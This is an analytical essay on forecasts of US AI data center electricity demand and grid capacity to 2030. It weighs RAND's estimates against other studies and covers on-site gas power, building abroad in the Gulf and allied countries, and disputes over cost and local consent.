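Forecasts of runaway data center growth have a poor record. In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025) used empirical data to respond to reports of "explosive" demand and warned about earlier forecasts of the same kind. The industry's flat power consumption in the years before the AI boom supports their caution. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet write that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigor, but that the electricity AI systems use is easier to analyze than the wider effects of deploying them.

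*Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) explains that forecasts that are too high lead utilities to overinvest at their customers' expense, while forecasts that are too low raise the risk of blackouts. Customers may already be paying for forecasts that are too high. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76 percent in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Ostrovsky reports that some observers blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts rather than any real rise in load. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

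In July 2025, the consulting firm London Economics compared projections of American data center demand with the number of chips that manufacturers could supply, and found that the projections would require 90 percent of the world's supply. Other countries buy too many chips for that to be realistic. Utilities base such projections largely on requests for grid connections, and a developer can apply in several places for a data center it intends to build only once.

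This objection applies to the utilities' method but has little force against RAND's, which starts from chip supply. A chip can be sold and installed only once, however many connection requests its buyer has filed, and London Economics itself treats chip supply as the real limit on demand. The customs data also make the 90 percent figure look less extreme than it did in 2025. If the United States keeps getting 72 percent of the world's chips, the projections are a quarter too high, though they would be about right if chip supply turned out a quarter larger than London Economics assumed.

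Koomey and colleagues' warning applies more directly, because RAND assumes that chip supply will keep growing at about the same rate until 2030. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Growth in the computing capacity of newly sold chips slowed from about 6 times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found that they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the main constraints on production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and manufacturers can expand both. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips.

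If the grid becomes the tighter constraint, as Morales suggests it already has, chip sales will be a less reliable guide to operating capacity. Companies might buy chips they cannot yet plug in. The chip count would then stay close to RAND's path while the power in use fell behind it.

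## The argument about the US grid and AI data centers moving abroad

The authors of the RAND report use their power estimates to make an argument about American competitiveness:

1. The United States cannot add power fast enough for the AI data centers that companies want to build there.
2. Companies therefore build some of those data centers in other countries.
3. The United States loses part of its lead in computing power, and the host countries may gain economic and military advantages.
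4. AI models in foreign data centers are easier to steal, because the United States has less oversight there.

Most of the obstacles RAND names are administrative. According to the key findings in TweakTown, grid connection requests take four to seven years in regions such as Virginia. Multistate transmission lines face complex permitting and local opposition. Data centers also need state and local permits, particularly for backup generators. Environmental commitments and regulations keep companies from using some readily available power, leaving them with renewable sources that are harder to scale.

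"AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth" calls for more research on the bottlenecks and says only that solutions "may include" simpler permitting for power plants, transmission lines and data centers. Mahmood and colleagues went further in their March 2025 comment to the White House science office, calling for federal action to increase energy capacity.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has likewise asked the government to lease military and Energy Department land for data centers, which would avoid state and local zoning, and to carry out one broad environmental review in place of many separate ones. It also wants the government to be able to require grid connections for projects critical to national security. Anthropic has an interest in these measures because it needs the power.

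### How much power the United States can add

Other RAND teams have since estimated how much power the country could add. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) reports their estimate of 82 GW of net available capacity by 2030, with 33 GW from plants on the public grid and 49 GW from on-site power. Developers have planned far more, 151 GW on the grid and 149 GW on-site. RAND discounted the grid plans by 78 percent and the on-site plans by 67 percent because developers never finish some projects, many plants cannot reliably produce their full capacity when demand peaks, and older plants will close.

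Plant retirements account for much of the capacity lost on the grid. RAND (2025) estimated that delaying half of the scheduled retirements would preserve 22 GW, which suggests that all of them would remove about 44 GW. It also found that raising project completion rates by five percentage points would add 26 GW and bring net capacity to about 58 GW. That implies a starting point of 32 GW, almost the same as the grid portion of the 82 GW, so this fairly small improvement would nearly double the grid's gain.

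If the United States keeps the 72 percent of AI computing capacity that customs records suggest it has, it would need 235 GW of RAND's world total of 327 GW in 2030, about 215 GW more than at the end of 2025. The 82 GW of new supply that RAND estimates would cover less than two-fifths of that increase, even if AI data centers got all of it. Ostrovsky's lower estimate, 100 GW for American AI data centers in 2030, implies an increase of only about 80 GW. The new supply would just cover that, leaving almost nothing for new factories, electric vehicles or other growth.

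RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates how much more capacity reforms could unlock by 2030.

| Barrier | Main proposals | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | Reuse the connections of existing plants, give developers better information | 65–130 GW |
| Supplemental generation | Let backup and on-site generators support the grid in emergencies | 11–106 GW |
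| Permits | Use federal land, combine environmental reviews | 16–54 GW |
| Underused transmission lines | Install technology that gets more out of existing lines | 0–7 GW |
| All four | | 92–297 GW |

Adding these gains to the 82 GW would give a total of 174 to 379 GW. The low end is short of the 215 GW needed on RAND's growth path, and the high end is well above it. But the high end includes 297 GW of gains, a figure RAND reached by adding up the best result for each barrier. The researchers warn that the reforms depend on one another, since a faster permit is of little use to a power plant that then waits years for a grid connection. Nearly half of the spread between the totals comes from supplemental generation, which is meant for emergencies and would not power a data center all year.

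A national total also hides large regional differences. Most of the planned grid additions are in Texas, while some other regions could lose capacity once old plants close. S&P Global found a national deficit of only 15 GW, but expected much of the new demand on the most constrained grids, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The magazine Works in Progress argues that the country has no energy shortage and that the problem is connecting new plants and data centers to the grid. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

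Virginia is among the slowest places to get power for a new data center. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites IEA figures that put the wait at up to seven years in Northern Virginia but one to three years in the United States overall. A company that cannot get power in Virginia can try Texas before it looks abroad. OpenAI had the first 147 MW of its campus in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months.

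The Energy Department has asked for suggestions of grid projects it could speed up. In response, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, recommended using existing plants, because permits, regulations and supply chains limit what anyone can build before 2030. Their most feasible single site, the Rockport Plant in Indiana, could provide an estimated 4.2 GW, about half of what the original report estimated one training run would need in 2030 if it weren't split across sites. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 22 locations, 17 of them owned by the Energy Department, and found that most had only moderate potential. In June 2026, RAND still listed permits and grid connections among the main barriers.

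### Generating power on-site

Many companies have responded to the queues by building their own gas plants. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this can get a data center running at least a year sooner. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect that by 2028 on-site power will supply more than half of the data center capacity added in the United States each year.

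Delaying a data center can cost more than paying higher electricity prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a 100 MW data center with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $270,000 an hour. Its electricity costs about $7,500 an hour at their assumed price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. They estimate that a one-year delay would reduce its value by $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of off-grid power across the continental United States, also concludes that speed matters more than energy costs.

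Power plants also cost little compared with the data centers they supply. Moody's expects the data center boom to require 45 GW of new generation through 2030 at a cost of $110 billion, according to The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). That is about $2.4 billion per gigawatt, or 6 percent of Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for an AI campus of the same size. More than 30 GW would come from natural gas, so environmental commitments seem less of an obstacle than the original report suggested. Google, for instance, is building a gas plant to power a Texas data center, and the plant could emit more carbon dioxide than San Francisco does.

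Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that on-site gas can supply campuses of several gigawatts, because such plants are hard to keep reliable and contractors have little experience at that scale. OpenAI is testing this in Shackelford County, Texas. SemiAnalysis reports that its off-grid campus there has 1.4 GW of computing equipment and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Together the engines can produce over 2.1 GW, leaving a margin for cooling and engine outages.

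Equipment may be the tighter limit. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028, and large transformers take more than two years to arrive. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) warns that shortages of electrical equipment can delay on-site and off-grid projects as well as the public grid. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that data centers would need about 110 GW of off-grid power in 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at its 2025 level. Howden considered that unlikely. RAND's figure of 49 GW is less than half as much.

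Data centers could also connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. RAND's 82 GW estimate assumes that they never reduce their use. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) suggests that flexible data centers could greatly reduce the need for new plants, because utilities build the grid for short peaks in demand. At $270,000 an hour, pausing a 100 MW data center for 40 hours a year would cost about $11 million, a small fraction of the cost of a one-year delay in connecting.

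### Whether companies build abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their financial model to compare ten countries, not including China. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) came first and the United States second, mainly because large projects start operating soonest there. Pilz and Heim commented on the paper.

| Country | Months from project approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
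| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

An additional one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. This supports RAND's claim that slow access to power could send data centers abroad. The American figure may be too favorable, because it is based on a state such as Texas and excludes early planning and permitting.

But many other countries also have long queues for grid connections. A new data center can wait up to ten years in the Netherlands and five to seven in the United Kingdom. The Gulf states can build faster because their governments can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. OpenAI is planning a large data center in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE.

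War has made the Gulf a less attractive place to build data centers. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, and its military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the region rose nineteenfold. If a prolonged war delayed construction by a year, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the UAE would fall to sixth place, with returns 7.8 percent below those in the United States.

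The Gulf also generates too little electricity to take over most of the American expansion. On RAND's growth path, the United States would be about 133 GW short in 2030 without reforms. At 60 percent utilization, data centers with that capacity would use 80 GW on average. The six Gulf states generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, an average of 91 GW for all purposes. They could build more power plants, but a shortage this large would more likely lead companies to spread some data centers across many countries and not build others at all.

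### What the United States could lose

In 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power, China 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. These shares are weak evidence of whether RAND's warning is coming true, because companies chose most of the sites running in 2025 before the report came out. The American share could also fall without any data center moving abroad, if construction stalled at home and continued elsewhere.

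China has the electricity to catch up but lacks the chips. According to Anthropic, it added more than 400 GW of power capacity in one year, while the United States added several dozen. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate China's AI chip production in 2025 at 1 to 4 percent of the American level, and US export controls limit what it can buy. A slow American grid would therefore help China much more if Chinese companies learned to produce competitive chips in large numbers.

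Location is also only one measure of the American lead. A data center that Microsoft owns in Kenya is still under American management, and the Kenyan government does not automatically control the models in it. But that government can tax, regulate and inspect the facility, and could cut off access in a crisis.

The claim about theft is the hardest to test. RAND expects sophisticated cyberattacks on data centers with advanced models wherever they are, but expects greater risk outside the United States. The Iranian strikes show that data centers abroad can be military targets, but they are not evidence that models there are easier to steal. The risk of theft also depends on what a company keeps at the site, but even a data center used only for inference needs a copy of the finished model, so keeping training in the United States would not remove that risk.

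Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States should build data centers in allied democracies. They consider these countries more dependable than the Gulf states, some of which have close ties to the Chinese government. They also propose joint research on security and common standards for reporting incidents. RAND's side replies that oversight is weaker anywhere outside US borders. That is a reason for strict security conditions on allied sites, but it doesn't show that a well-protected site in Canada would be riskier than a poorly protected one in Texas. Allied sites may be less useful as a quick substitute because projects in Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom take a long time.

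### Disputes over cost and local consent

Faster expansion at home also has opponents, many of whom object to the cost. Arshad reports a Cornell University study of four American grids, which found that data centers paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025. Data centers also raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20 percent in California's southern Bay Area. Wholesale prices make up 30 to 50 percent of a household bill, so an increase of that size would add 6 to 10 percent to the bill if utilities passed it on in full. The researchers found that lower-income and rural households bear the heaviest burden. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) also finds that higher data center demand makes the grid more expensive to run.

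Supporters of the expansion reply that the problem is who pays. Omaar and Pasricha (2026) argue in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* that people often misattribute the causes of these problems and that policymakers too often target the scale of AI deployment. According to the University of Houston, utilities increasingly require large data center companies to bring their own power, or firm contracts for it, before connecting to the grid. This would protect households from some of the cost, but perhaps only temporarily, because most operators plan to switch from on-site power to the grid when they can.

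Critics also warn that utilities will build for demand that never arrives. The Columbus Free Press reports that Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, called a RAND forecast of 347 GW by 2030 "extreme" and cited other forecasts below 100 GW. The newspaper describes the 347 GW as an "upper confidence" forecast, but RAND's published total is 327 GW. The newspaper also cites a 2018 study of 12 western US utilities, most of which had overestimated demand in the mid-2000s.

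In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, CSIS replies that setbacks at individual companies do not change the long-term growth in demand, and points to more than 80 GW of American data center capacity in development for 2030. This would not reassure a utility that builds a plant for one customer, who may still cancel. Firm contracts answer the objection better because they shift more of the risk to the data center company. Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg, in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*, recommend planning across the whole power system to keep options open.

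Local opposition has grown since the RAND report listed it as an obstacle to transmission lines. In November 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The places that held votes were probably more hostile than average, but a national survey that summer found that 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area. Residents have reason to want a say because they live with the noise, construction and pollution while much of the benefit goes elsewhere.

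The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that cites the RAND report, replies that people who call for limiting energy use or slowing deployment mistake "a policy failure for a physical inevitability." That addresses the claim that the country cannot supply the power, but not the objections of residents who don't want a data center nearby even if it can. Building on federal land would avoid local zoning but also take the decision away from those residents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest offering faster approval to data centers that use clean energy, invest in the grid or commit to paying more tax, which would give local governments something to bargain with.
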